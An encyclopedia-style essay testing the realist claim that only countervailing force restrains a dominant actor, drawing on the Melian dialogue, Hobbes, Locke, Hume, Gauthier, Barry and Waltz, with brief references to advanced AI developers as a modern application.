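# Balance of power and the claim that only countervailing force restrains a dominant actor

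## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A balance of power is a condition in which no single actor is strong enough to dominate the rest. Historians and diplomats have used the phrase for centuries, mostly about states. A long tradition of political argument based on this idea holds that a promise restrains a powerful party only while someone else can punish it for breaking its word. On this view, treaties, constitutions and pledges stop restraining a party that no longer has anyone to fear. Among scholars, the realist school of international relations has emphasized this claim most. Others apply it to presidents and parliaments, to large firms and their small suppliers, and in recent years to the companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence.

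### Athens and Melos, 416 BC

Discussions of the claim usually go back to a negotiation on the small Greek island of Melos. Athens and Sparta fought each other, with interruptions, from 431 to 404 BC. Athens led the Delian League, an alliance that had become an empire, and controlled nearly every island in the Aegean. Melos, whose people descended from Spartan colonists, was the exception. The Melians stayed neutral at first and turned openly hostile only after Athenian troops had plundered their land. In the summer of 416 BC, 38 ships landed about 3,400 soldiers on the island, and the Athenian generals sent envoys to negotiate before doing any harm.

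In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the talks between Athens and Melos as a dialogue. He was in exile and did not hear them, so the speeches are his reconstruction. The Athenians demanded that Melos become a tribute-paying ally and keep its land, or face destruction. They said they would not pretend to have a right to the island and did not want to hear that the Melians had done no wrong, because both sides knew that questions of right arise only between equals in power. Otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

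The Melians argued that fair dealing protects everybody and that the Athenians might need it themselves, since their own fall would bring heavy vengeance. They asked to remain neutral. The envoys refused, because Athens's subjects believed that cities stayed independent only by being strong, and would take a free Melos as proof of Athenian fear. The Melians asked whether other neutral cities would not see their own future in this and become enemies. The envoys doubted it, because mainlanders felt free and would be slow to take precautions. Athens worried more about restless islanders and subjects. The Melians then placed their hope in the fortune of war, in gods who would favour just men, and in Sparta, which they thought bound to help its kin if only for shame. The envoys replied that an ally looks for superior strength and cares little for the goodwill of those asking for help, and that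 the Spartans were unlikely to cross to an island while Athens ruled the sea.

The Melians refused to submit and offered a treaty of friendship and neutrality instead. The Athenians walled the city in. The defenders captured weak stretches of the siege line twice and brought in grain once, but Thucydides records no Spartan relief. The city surrendered in the winter. The encyclopedia article *Athens and Melos* attributes the surrender to starvation and dissent inside the walls. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent five hundred colonists there.

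The Melos episode is weaker evidence for the claim than its fame suggests. Athens had declined to make a treaty with Melos, so it did not break one. Eleven years earlier, when Mytilene surrendered after a failed revolt, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men and enslave the rest. It reversed the decision the next day, though it still executed a little over a thousand people. The defeated Mytileneans were no more able to punish Athens than the Melians were, so something else must explain the different outcomes, perhaps the debate in Athens or a war that had made the Athenians harsher by 416.

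The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* also finds the envoys' reasoning bad by its own standards. Melos was no real threat, and its destruction did not change the course of the war. Athens went on to attack Sicily, overestimated its strength, and was defeated a few years later. In 405 BC a Spartan general expelled the Athenian colonists and brought the surviving Melians home. These reversals came too late to help the men of Melos.

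The remedy depends partly on the translation. In the older English text, justice arises between "equals in power", so the weak need strength of their own. The version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead refers to parties under "equal compulsion". On the entry's reading, this means the weak need a law that binds both sides and an authority to enforce it.

### Three versions of the claim

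The claim that only power restrains power has three possible versions, and writers often treat evidence for the weakest as evidence for the strongest.

On the strict version of the claim, only force restrains a dominant actor. The envoys at Melos took roughly this view, and Hobbes put it most famously when he wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Some lawyers have held it too. An article in Russia in Global Affairs quotes Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote in his 1905 treatise that a law of nations can exist only where there is an equilibrium between its members. It also quotes Walter Alison Phillips, who argued in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that without a central authority the only sanction behind international law is the powers' capacity to hold each other in check. The profession never settled on this view. Alfred and Detlev Vagts, in their history of the idea, *The Balance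 of Power in International Law* (1979), noted that earlier jurists had disagreed about it and that most international lawyers of their own day would think it improbable that international law depends on a balance of power. The strict version is also the easiest to refute, because a few clear cases of an actor keeping an inconvenient promise when nobody could force it to would be enough.

In the cost version, an agreement holds to the extent that breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose that breaking it would bring a gain *g*, and that others would respond with probability *p* by imposing a cost *c*. A party that is indifferent to risk keeps the agreement while *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. The cost can come from armed retaliation, but also from lost trade or the refusal of future partners to sign anything. A small penalty is enough to deter a breach that would bring only a small gain,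 which explains why very unequal parties can keep minor agreements for decades without threats.

If a bad conscience counts as a cost, the cost version of the claim becomes untestable, because every kept promise confirms it and no evidence could count against it. The French writer Raymond Aron made a similar complaint about the realist Hans Morgenthau, who described all politics as a struggle for power. If Napoleon, Stalin and Louis XVI were all doing the same thing, Aron wrote, the proposition is "incontestable, but not very instructive". To keep the cost version testable, one has to count only the costs that other parties impose and leave out guilt, habit and belief.

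On the plural version, the balance of power is one restraint among several, alongside shared interests, domestic institutions, law and convictions about right. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* quotes a passage in which Morgenthau himself comes close to this view. He wrote that international law disappears where states have neither a community of interests nor a balance of power. The wording leaves room for law that rests on common interest alone, which the strict version does not allow. A single case will rarely refute the plural version, but one can ask how much restraint remains when the balance is gone and the other restraints are still in place.

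### What "realism" means

In the study of politics, realism is the view that international politics is mainly competitive. It holds that states are the principal actors, that they look after their own security and interests, and that they struggle for power because there is no government above them. Realism is usually contrasted with idealism or liberalism, which put more weight on norms and cooperation.

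The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two generations of realists. Classical realists of the mid-twentieth century, such as Morgenthau, traced conflict largely to a human appetite for power. Neorealists, the most influential being Kenneth Waltz, trace it to the absence of a common government, which forces even peaceful states to watch one another. Not all realists dismiss morality. Morgenthau thought that a man who was nothing but "political man" would be a beast, and that one who was nothing but "moral man" would be a fool. Political philosophers also use "realism" for the view that politics should not be treated as a branch of ethics. The review article *Political realism and international relations* warns that the word covers a wide variety of approaches, some liberal and some radical.

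Realism also does not commit anyone to building counterweights, and a person who believes that only force restrains can still misjudge whom it needs to restrain. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (July 1939), E. H. Carr held that order rests on power and that, where nobody can enforce peace, the way to achieve it is to satisfy dissatisfied powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as a case for appeasing Germany. It adds that realists in the foreign policy establishments of the 1930s had helped to weaken the League of Nations, which was meant to organise joint resistance to aggressors.

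### A vocabulary, from a valley without police

Six farmers in a valley too remote for any court to reach might share one water channel and agree to take turns at the sluice. They would live in *anarchy*, which means that no authority above the parties can enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, and the water may run on schedule for years.

Suppose the largest landowner now employs forty hands and the other five farms employ five each. She has *preponderance*, a large superiority over the others. Preponderance over a whole system of states is called *hegemony*. If she could defeat all her neighbours, singly or combined, with losses she would accept, she is also a *dominant actor*. If she had only ten hands against their twenty-five, she would still be the strongest but could not dominate them, and the valley would have a *balance of power*, a distribution of power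 in which no actor can dominate the rest.

*Rough parity* is a narrower condition in which two or more leading actors are close enough in power that none could expect to defeat another without heavy losses, as with two farms of twenty hands each. Parity may give the four small farms little protection, since the two large ones can agree to share the channel between them.

Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, call that phrase vague, mainly because it mixes a description of how power is distributed with a view of how it should be. Only the description matters for testing the claim. Whether a balance is good is part of what the evidence has to settle.

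*Countervailing force* is the ability of others to make an actor lose more than it would gain by breaking an agreement. Hired muscle is one source. Owning the only bridge to the market could be another, since closing it for one harvest could cost the landowner more than the extra water would earn her. When she begins to hire muscle, neighbours who hire their own or promise to defend one another are *balancing*. A neighbour who goes to work for her in the hope of keeping his turn at the sluice is *bandwagoning*.

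Suppose next that she offers to build a better sluice on her own land and promises to respect the old turns. All six would get more water if she kept her word, but once the gate is built she can shut it whenever she likes. The neighbours may refuse because she will later gain by breaking her promise and cannot convince them now that she won't. This is a *commitment problem*. The Melians had one too, although neither side mentions it in the dialogue. Nothing in the Athenian offer could stop Athens from raising the tribute once Melos had given up its walls.

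A *self-enforcing agreement* avoids the difficulty. Each party keeps it without an outside enforcer because breaking it would leave that party worse off. If the landowner controls the water and a neighbour controls the bridge, each can hurt the other, so their bargain needs no judge. Some such agreements need no threat either. Drivers would keep to one side of the road without any police, and a lorry driver does so even though his lorry would be damaged less than the other vehicle in most collisions.

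*Decisive strategic advantage*, a term from writing about advanced AI, is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and to keep that position. Dominance doesn't require the ability to keep it. A landowner who could beat everyone else in her valley this summer is dominant, but she may lose her workers to a better employer next year. If she also owned the valley's only spring and could stop anyone from digging a well, she would be unlikely to lose her position.

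In these terms, Athens in 416 BC was not a dominant actor. It had preponderance at sea and could crush any single island, but it could not defeat Sparta and its allies, who eventually defeated it. Greece as a whole had something like a balance of power, but Athens still destroyed Melos because Sparta, the one power able to punish Athens, did not come. A balance among strong powers protects a weak party only if one of them thinks that party is worth defending.

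### Three questions

The rest of the claim depends on whether an actor breaks its agreements once nobody can punish it. This is hard to test because strong parties choose what they sign, so a promise that a powerful state has kept may have required only what the state already wanted to do. The informative cases are those in which the other side lost its power to retaliate and keeping the promise then became burdensome.

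The two sides at Melos disagreed about whether others combine against a rising power. The Melians expected the neutral cities to turn on Athens, and the Athenians expected them to do nothing. Both views are plausible. Waiting lets a rival grow, but resistance is a burden that each possible ally would rather leave to others. Findings about rising powers also may not apply to a power that is already dominant, since combining against it may be hopeless.

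Thucydides can be used to argue that parity brings restraint and peace, or that it brings war. Melos suffered because it was so much weaker than Athens. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he traced the whole Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta, in other words to a rival catching up. Restraint and peace can also exist without each other. The Athenians offered Melos peace, but only if it paid tribute and gave up control of its own affairs, and two equal powers may respect each other's borders for years while both prepare to fight.

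A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. If unpunished actors break their word and others do not combine against them, restraint will not arise by itself and has to be deliberately designed. If others do combine but parity brings war, the remedy may do more harm than the abuse. If actors often keep their word when nobody can punish them, the strict version of the claim is false, whatever the answers to the other two questions.

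Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the claim. Philosophical argument can show what follows if people are fearful and self-interested, but not how many of them are. Formal models make this reasoning more precise. They can be used to calculate how much a party must lose by breaking a promise before the promise becomes believable, and to prove that an outcome is possible, but not that it is common. The historical record involves real stakes and can refute any claim that something "always" happens or that "only" one thing works. But its cases are few and influence one another, and nobody can rerun the Peloponnesian War with a stronger Melos. Experiments with people or AI agents can change the distribution of power and hold the rest fixed, which is the cleanest way to find a cause. But the stakes are small, the games are short, and the players may not behave like governments.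 Observation of AI developers and governments today comes closest to the case that worries many current writers, but it covers only a few years, relies heavily on what the parties disclose about themselves, and so far includes no actor that has escaped restraint by all its rivals.

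## Hobbes on equality and the agent whom nobody can threaten

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who wrote the line about covenants and the sword, wanted a single ruler with undivided power. He thought a balance of power inside a state would end in civil war. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, after England had fought such a war, and he was looking for a form of government that would not collapse from within. He starts from the premise that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Most of what he says about promises depends on this premise, and his conclusions change for anyone who has nothing to fear from others.

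### Why near-equals fight

In the thirteenth chapter, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he denies that this makes them safe. The weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thinks that minds differ even less than bodies, and his evidence is that nearly everyone seems content with their own share of wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* interprets him as assuming only that no one is invulnerable and that no one can expect to dominate the rest.

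Hobbes argues that people with equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Someone who plants a good field can expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps the planter's life or liberty. The new owner then faces the same danger. Since nobody can trust the rest, Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable protection is to strike first and master as many people as possible, until no other power is great enough to be a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Neighbours who might otherwise have been content with little must then expand too, because defence alone would not keep them alive for long.

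Everyone in Hobbes's state of nature has a reason to become the one person whom nobody can endanger, but their equality prevents any of them from doing so. Hobbes calls the result a war of every man against every man. By war he means a known readiness to fight, just as foul weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than one shower.

He doubted that the whole world had ever lived like this. Researchers have recently simulated such conditions with AI agents, but Hobbes had to argue from what he could see, such as people who lock their chests against their own servants, countries that had slid into civil war, and kings. Kings have no one above them, and they stand like gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, keeping forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Hobbes thought this did less harm than a war among individuals, because each king protects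 the work of his own subjects. He proposed no sovereign over the kings, so they would remain armed rivals.

### Promises between people who can kill one another

Hobbes holds that people without a government may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive, which in practice gives everyone a right to everything. He thinks it is rational for them to seek peace and give up part of that right, provided that others do the same. In the next chapter, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he asks how they could rely on each other's word. He uses "covenant" to mean a bargain in which at least one side delivers later. Suppose one farmer agrees to dig a ditch in spring and another promises him part of the harvest in autumn. If neither has done anything yet, they face a commitment problem, since any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant because whoever goes first "does but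 betray himselfe to his enemy".

A common power over both farmers removes the suspicion. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes says this power must threaten a punishment greater than the benefit that people expect from breaking the covenant. This is the inequality of the cost version, *p* × *c* > *g*, with a ruler strong enough to bring *p* close to 1.

Hobbes holds that some promises create obligations even without a common power. A prisoner who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it. A weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. He does not claim that people usually keep such promises.

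Hobbes then answers an opponent who says that there is no such thing as justice. He calls this opponent the Fool, echoing a psalm in which a fool says in his heart that there is no God. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes’s Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, calls the passage startling and remarks that Hobbes was open to the same charges. The Fool accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one may be called unjust. But he asks why a reasonable person should not break a covenant when he would gain by it, above all when the gain would let him ignore other men's reproaches and power. The Fool's main example is seizing a kingdom.

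Hobbes narrows the question to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can enforce performance. He replies first that a reckless act that happens to turn out well was still unreasonable when the person did it. His second reply is that nobody can survive a war of all against all without allies. A man who lets it be known that he thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot count on that for his safety. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and that if he does win it, he will have taught others to take it from him in the same way.

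In this reply, the penalty for cheating is exclusion, which doesn't require force. So Hobbes does not consistently hold the strict version of the claim, although he supplied its slogan. He allows that the loss of future allies can also give a person enough reason to keep a promise.

Hobbes's reply is vulnerable even among equals, because a careful cheat would not announce his opinions and some cheats go undetected. Hobbes can only answer that relying on this is a bad bet, and whether he is right depends on the odds. Suppose a rebel would gain *G* if he succeeded, with probability *s*, and lose *L* if he failed. The attempt is worth making when *s* × *G* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *L*. If he values his life at ten times the crown, he needs a better than 91 percent chance of success, which nobody has in a world of near-equals. A person with far more power than everyone else could have it.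 Hobbes's argument then gives that person no reason to hold back, and the warning about teaching others does not apply if the others could never do the same.

### Why Hobbes wanted one sword

The famous line comes from the seventeenth chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, in which Hobbes explains why people need a state. He considers whether a group could protect itself simply by being large, and a defender of the balance of power could fully accept his answer. He says that no fixed number is enough, because safety depends on comparison with the enemy. A group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious enough to tempt him to attack.

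But Hobbes thinks a group whose members each follow their own judgment cannot keep up even this much deterrence. They disagree about how to use their strength and obstruct one another, so a few people acting together can subdue them. They may unite for a single war, but once they have beaten the common enemy, their interests diverge and they fight among themselves. He therefore concludes that they must transfer all their power to one man or one assembly.

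The subjects make the covenant with each other, and the sovereign, as Hobbes calls the holder of that power, promises them nothing in return. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign could not make a covenant with them. He could not make one with the people as a single party, because they are not a single party until they have a sovereign. If he made a separate covenant with each person, there would be no judge when one of them accused him of breaking it and another denied this, and the dispute would again be settled by force. Covenants have no force except what the public sword gives them, and the sovereign holds that sword. It follows that the sovereign cannot commit a breach, and that his subjects can never justly punish him. Hobbes grants that a sovereign may act wickedly, but denies that this is injustice in the strict sense, which means breaking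 a covenant.

Hobbes also rejects dividing sovereign power. In *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution* of a commonwealth, he writes that "Powers divided mutually destroy each other". Where an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of another assembly, he sees three factions and no government. He compares this to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, and says the likeness would be exact if a third had grown out of the other side. He blames the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power.

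One civil war is weak evidence for a general law, and Hobbes had lived through it as a partisan. In the same chapter he complains that Englishmen had envied the prosperity of the Low Countries, but he does not ask why the Dutch Republic, a federation of seven self-governing provinces, had grown rich with its powers divided.

Hobbes also describes countervailing force working as later realists say it does. Some kings, he writes, accept less power than they need and hope to take it back later, but they reason badly, because foreign powers will support anyone who tries to hold them to their promises. The Pope supported Thomas Becket, the archbishop of Canterbury, against Henry II over liberties of the Church that William the Conqueror had sworn to respect, and the French supported the English barons against King John. Hobbes agrees that outside force can keep a king to his word, but he lists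 this among the diseases of a state because it leads to rebellion and war. His premise that covenants need a sword therefore leaves open whether there should be one sword above everybody or several that deter each other. Anyone who quotes him in support of a balance needs a further argument that several swords can keep the peace.

### An agent with irresistible power

Hobbes himself drops the equality premise when he turns to religion. In the thirty-first chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he bases God's right to rule on irresistible power, not on people's gratitude for having been created. By nature, everyone had a right to rule over everyone else, but nobody could enforce that right, so people protected themselves by agreeing to set up a sovereign. Hobbes writes that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule and defend himself and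 the others at his own discretion. He reads the Book of Job in the same way. Job suffers although he is innocent, and God answers his complaint by pointing to his own power, not to anything Job has done.

On this account, people turn to a social contract when none of them can overpower the rest. Hobbes says that a man with irresistible power would defend his subjects as well as rule them, but he gives no reason why such a man would protect them.

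Hobbes infers that such a ruler would have a right to rule from the fact that nobody could stop him. The inference is valid only because Hobbes uses "right" to mean a freedom to act, which only a covenant or danger to oneself can take away. Someone who thinks that people owe each other decent treatment before any covenant will say that the ruler has the ability to rule but not the right. This disagreement is about morality, so no fact about power will settle it.

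Whether any human being could come close to this position depends on what counts as power. Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, shows that in his early political works Hobbes argued for equality by comparing only strength, wit and knowledge, and treated riches, office and friends as signs or channels of those natural abilities. Field argues that by *Leviathan* Hobbes had come to see a person's power as something society makes, which may be unrelated to natural faculties. If that is right, the similarity of human bodies shows much less than he first thought, because one of two physically similar people may have a treasury and two hundred guards. In *Leviathan*, equality rests mostly on the chance that the weak can plot in secret or combine, and both depend on their being able to reach the strong person and trust each other.

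Hobbes also says that people in the state of nature discover who is stronger only by fighting. Much of what restrains them is uncertainty about who would win. An actor whose superiority was obvious to everyone beforehand would not feel that restraint, even if it had no more power than one whose superiority became clear only in the fight.

Plato had imagined a different kind of immunity some two thousand years earlier. In the second book of the *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia, usually called Gyges, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon uses the story to support a theory of justice. On this theory, people would most like to do wrong without being punished, and they most fear suffering wrong without being able to take revenge. Those who can neither do wrong with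 impunity nor avoid suffering it agree to prohibit both. Glaucon adds that a man who had the power to do wrong would be mad to make such an agreement with anyone. In the terms of the cost version, the ring makes *p* zero because nobody can catch the shepherd, and irresistible power makes *c* zero because nobody can hurt its holder. The product is zero either way, so any gain makes breach worthwhile.

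In 1751 David Hume considered the same situation from the side of the victims. In the third section of his enquiry into morals, which modern editions print in *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thinks we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would not be bound by justice towards them. In his view, rules of justice exist only for their usefulness, and they would have no use between such unequal parties. The creatures would hold their possessions only by our permission.

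Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians tempted them to imagine they were in the same position there, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He evidently thought they had misjudged the case, since he wrote that they were "tempted". His other example is women. Men in many countries had the combined strength to keep them in something like slavery, yet women were usually able to break up the men's alliance and win a share of rights. Hume's extreme case is very rare among human beings, and people on the stronger side are apt to believe they are in it when they are not.

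Such an agent doesn't need a covenant for safety, which is why Hobbes's equals make one. It may still want things that are hard to get by force, such as honest advice or inventive work, and the weak will offer these more freely if they trust its promises. But the agent then has a commitment problem, like the landowner with her sluice. It might do better if it could give up some of its immunity so that somebody could punish it for breaking its promises.

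*Leviathan* itself contains a covenant of this unequal kind. Besides the kingdom God holds by nature, Hobbes describes a kingdom God holds over the Jews by pact. No one could compel God to keep his side, so Hobbes did not think that irresistible power makes covenants impossible. In such a covenant, the weaker party's confidence has to rest on what it believes about the stronger party's character.

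### Locke's lions, and who judges the sovereign

John Locke attacked absolute monarchy in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). In section 93 he ridicules the idea that people leaving the state of nature would put everyone under law except one man, who would keep all his natural freedom and gain power and impunity. He says they would have to be foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to let lions devour them. In section 137 he argues that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Locke's named opponent was the royalist Robert Filmer, but the argument also applies to Hobbes's sovereign.

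Hobbes anticipated this objection. He wrote that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the horrors of civil war, and that rulers have no interest in weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength consists in theirs. The twentieth century gives many reasons to doubt the comparison with civil war, since several governments killed more of their own people than die in most civil wars. The point about interest is stronger, but it holds only as long as the ruler needs healthy and willing subjects. A prince who lived off a silver mine worked by captives and hired foreign soldiers with the proceeds would have much less to lose by ruining everyone else.

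Locke wanted a government limited by law, which Hobbes had already argued against. If the law stands above the sovereign, Hobbes wrote, then there must be a judge above him with the power to punish him. That judge is then the sovereign, and for the same reason needs another above him, "and so continually without end". Hobbes thought the only way to end this regress is to accept somebody whom nobody can judge.

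The American philosopher Jean Hampton made this regress central to *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), where she argued that Hobbes cannot stop it at the sovereign. He lets subjects resist when their lives are in danger and says their obligation ends when the sovereign stops protecting them, so each subject must judge whether that moment has come. Since the sovereign's power consists of his subjects' obedience, they have only lent it to him. He rules for as long as enough of them prefer obeying him to replacing him, so the regress ends with the people. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall saw this danger and called *Leviathan* a rebel's catechism. The encyclopedia entry on Hobbes's moral and political philosophy reports that more recent commentators regard these limits on obedience as the Achilles' heel of the theory, but it leaves open whether they are right.

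Hobbes also assumes that judges must form a hierarchy, each above the last. They could instead have the power to punish one another, and James Madison later designed a constitution around that possibility.

Hampton's answer works well for ordinary rulers, who depend on soldiers, tax collectors and workers. It supports Field's point that a sovereign's effective power can vary severely while its formal authority stays the same. But the answer depends on the ruler's need for obedience. The regress would stop at a sovereign that could govern without anyone's cooperation.

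### Does mutual advantage leave out the powerless?

Philosophers in the late twentieth century revived Hobbes's approach as a theory of justice, usually called justice as mutual advantage because it counts rules as just when self-interested people would each gain by accepting them. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave it its most developed form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), partly as a better answer to the Fool. Gauthier asks whether people are better off being the kind who keep agreements with others of the same kind. Other people can often tell which kind they are dealing with, and they leave those they take for cheats out of their agreements.

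His result can be put as arithmetic. Score the outcome of exploiting someone as 1 and being exploited as 0. Let *a* be the value of everyone going their own way and *b* the value of honest cooperation, with *b* greater than *a*. A fraction *r* of the population are keepers, meaning people who keep agreements with other keepers. Let *m* be the chance that two keepers recognise each other and cooperate, and *e* the chance that a cheat fools a keeper. A keeper can then expect *a* + *rm*(*b* − *a*) − (1 − *r*)*ea*, while a cheat can expect *a* + *re*(1 − *a*). Being a keeper pays when

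*m* / *e* > (1 − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*a* / (*r*(*b* − *a*)).

If *a* is one third, *b* is two thirds and half the population are keepers, then keepers must recognise each other at least three times as often as cheats fool them. That seems achievable in a village. But the condition depends on *b* − *a*, the agent's gain from honest cooperation compared with going without it. If a strong agent does so well alone that cooperation is worth only 0.4 to it, with *a* still at one third, the required ratio rises to fifteen. If cooperation adds nothing, honesty is never the better choice, however reliably keepers recognise each other.

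Gauthier tries to block this with a rule that nobody may count in *a* what they get by making others worse off. He defends the rule with a story in which masters notice that whips and guards are expensive, and offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, so a bargain that only reflects past coercion will not last. The story shows why a master who needs voluntary service should start from fair terms, but it gives no reason to a master who can easily afford the whips and guards.

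The British political theorist Brian Barry pressed the objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989). If justice is whatever suits all the parties given their bargaining strength, then people with no bargaining strength get nothing from it, though they are the people we most expect it to protect. Barry concluded that mutual advantage is the wrong basis for justice. He defended justice as impartiality, in which rules must be acceptable from everyone's point of view, whatever their strength. Gauthier largely accepted the implication. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. He thought we may care for them out of affection, but self-interest does not require it.

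Peter Vanderschraaf, in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), argued that both sides had conceded too much. The objection assumes that only those who contribute can claim a share, but a theory of mutual advantage need not include that rule. He describes a society in which able people deal with each other repeatedly and treat anyone who neglects the helpless as if he had cheated one of them. Each able person then does best by looking after the helpless, even though the helpless cannot punish anybody. Such a custom could sustain itself, although a custom of ignoring the helpless could too. The custom of care works only because the able can hurt one another. If one of them became too powerful for all the rest to punish, it would no longer protect the helpless or anyone else from that person.

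Barry and Gauthier were partly answering different questions. Barry asked how the strong ought to behave, and Gauthier asked what reason a self-interested agent has to behave that way. Both may be right. A dominant agent may act unjustly by breaking its word to people who cannot resist, even if its own interests give it no reason to keep its word.

### Having a reason and being forced

Hobbes recognized that an agent can have a reason to keep a promise when nobody can make it do so. He wrote that only two things in human nature strengthen a person's word: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He called this pride "a Generosity too rarely found to be presumed on", and in the next chapter he mentions a rare nobleness in people who scorn to owe their comfort to fraud. Pride of this kind may come more easily to the powerful, who lose less by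 keeping an inconvenient promise.

Hobbes's laws of nature tell people to keep their covenants, deal fairly and seek peace, and he says that they apply to sovereigns as well. In the state of nature, danger excuses people from acting on these laws, since whoever behaves well first becomes prey. An agent whom nobody can threaten does not have that excuse. But it also lacks the fear of death, which Hobbes thought drew people to peace, so on his theory it has the weakest incentive to keep its covenants.

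Plato's reply to Glaucon gives a reason to be just that does not depend on other people. In the rest of the *Republic*, he argues that a tyrant who can satisfy every wish becomes a slave to his appetites, and that a person is better off being just, with or without the ring. Few readers have found every step convincing. But if Plato is right, the shepherd harms himself by killing the king, even though nobody will ever catch him.

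The landowner in the valley might keep the old turns at the sluice for reasons like these, because she is fond of her neighbours or thinks it beneath her to cheat them. She would then have good reason to keep her word, although her neighbours could not force her to. But they cannot treat her reasons as a substitute for the power to force her unless they know a good deal about her and about the nephew who will inherit the farm and its forty hands, and who may not share her affections.

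The strict version of the claim says that a dominant actor never keeps its word for reasons like hers when doing so is against its interests. Hobbes said only that such motives were too rare to rely on. That is an estimate of how often people act on them, and he based it on his opinion of mankind, not on a count of cases.

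## Realist theories of how states respond to a rising power

Hobbes said little about how the armed kings he described would respond when one of them grows much stronger than the rest. If the others combine against him, together they may provide the restraint that Hobbes assigned to a single sovereign. If they stand aside or join him, he may gain something like irresistible power.

### Hume on confederacies

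David Hume argued in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) that the ancient Greeks understood the idea. Among their cities, he wrote, "every prevailing power was sure to meet with a confederacy against it", often joined by its former friends. Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won a great victory at Leuctra, then switched to Sparta's side. Hume thought it mattered little whether envy or prudence moved the Greeks, since the effects were the same. He wrote that the leading state made enemies however moderately it behaved, and compared this to ostracism, the Athenian practice of expelling citizens who had risen too far above the rest.

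Rome was Hume's great exception. It conquered its neighbours one after another and never met a general alliance. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral in Rome's war with Hannibal until Hannibal was winning, and then signed a treaty to help him. The kings Massinissa, Attalus and Prusias fought on Rome's side and, in Hume's phrase, forged their own chains. Hume gives credit to one ruler, Hiero of Syracuse. Although Hiero was an ally of Rome, he sent help to Carthage when it was at war with its own troops, because nobody could have resisted Rome if Carthage fell.

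Hume's "sure to" therefore mixes description with advice. Prudent rulers oppose the strongest power, but many rulers are imprudent. He admitted that governments in his own time followed the maxim little more than those in antiquity had. He also thought a country could take such opposition too far. He blamed British vehemence for more than half of Britain's wars with France, and complained that allies who counted on British forces refused reasonable peace terms. He expected very large monarchies to decay even if no one opposed them. Their nobles would not serve on remote frontiers, so the ruler would have to hire foreigners, who would eventually turn on him.

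### Waltz and balances that nobody intends

Hume's account depends on the good sense of rulers. Kenneth Waltz tried to do without that assumption in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism. He held that balances of power form wherever states exist under anarchy and want to survive.

In balance-of-power theory, states must look after themselves because they exist under anarchy. Some want only to survive and others want to rule the world, but a state has to survive to get anything else. States that neglect their defence suffer, and others notice and copy what works. After Prussia defeated Austria and France between 1866 and 1871, for example, other governments copied its general staff and reserve system. So when one state pulls ahead, the others build up their own strength or ally with each other, and a new balance forms.

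A balance of power can form even if no state wants one. Waltz compared states to firms in a competitive market. Each firm wants a high price, but together they drive the price down, and a firm that ignores the competition goes bankrupt.

Waltz also explained why states should prefer the weaker side. Politicians in a party often rush to support the candidate who seems likely to win, since losing does not endanger them and the winner has jobs to hand out. States that help a winner, by contrast, may put themselves in its power. He concluded that secondary states, if they are free to choose, join the weaker side, where they are safer and their partners value them more.

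Waltz sought to explain the tendency of the whole system, not to forecast what any one state will do. He remarked that nobody expects the theory of gravitation to explain the wayward path of a falling leaf. A small state joining the strongest power therefore does not refute his theory, nor does a decade in which no state resists that power. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990), pointed out that many of his followers nevertheless used his ideas to explain the policies of particular governments, which requires further assumptions.

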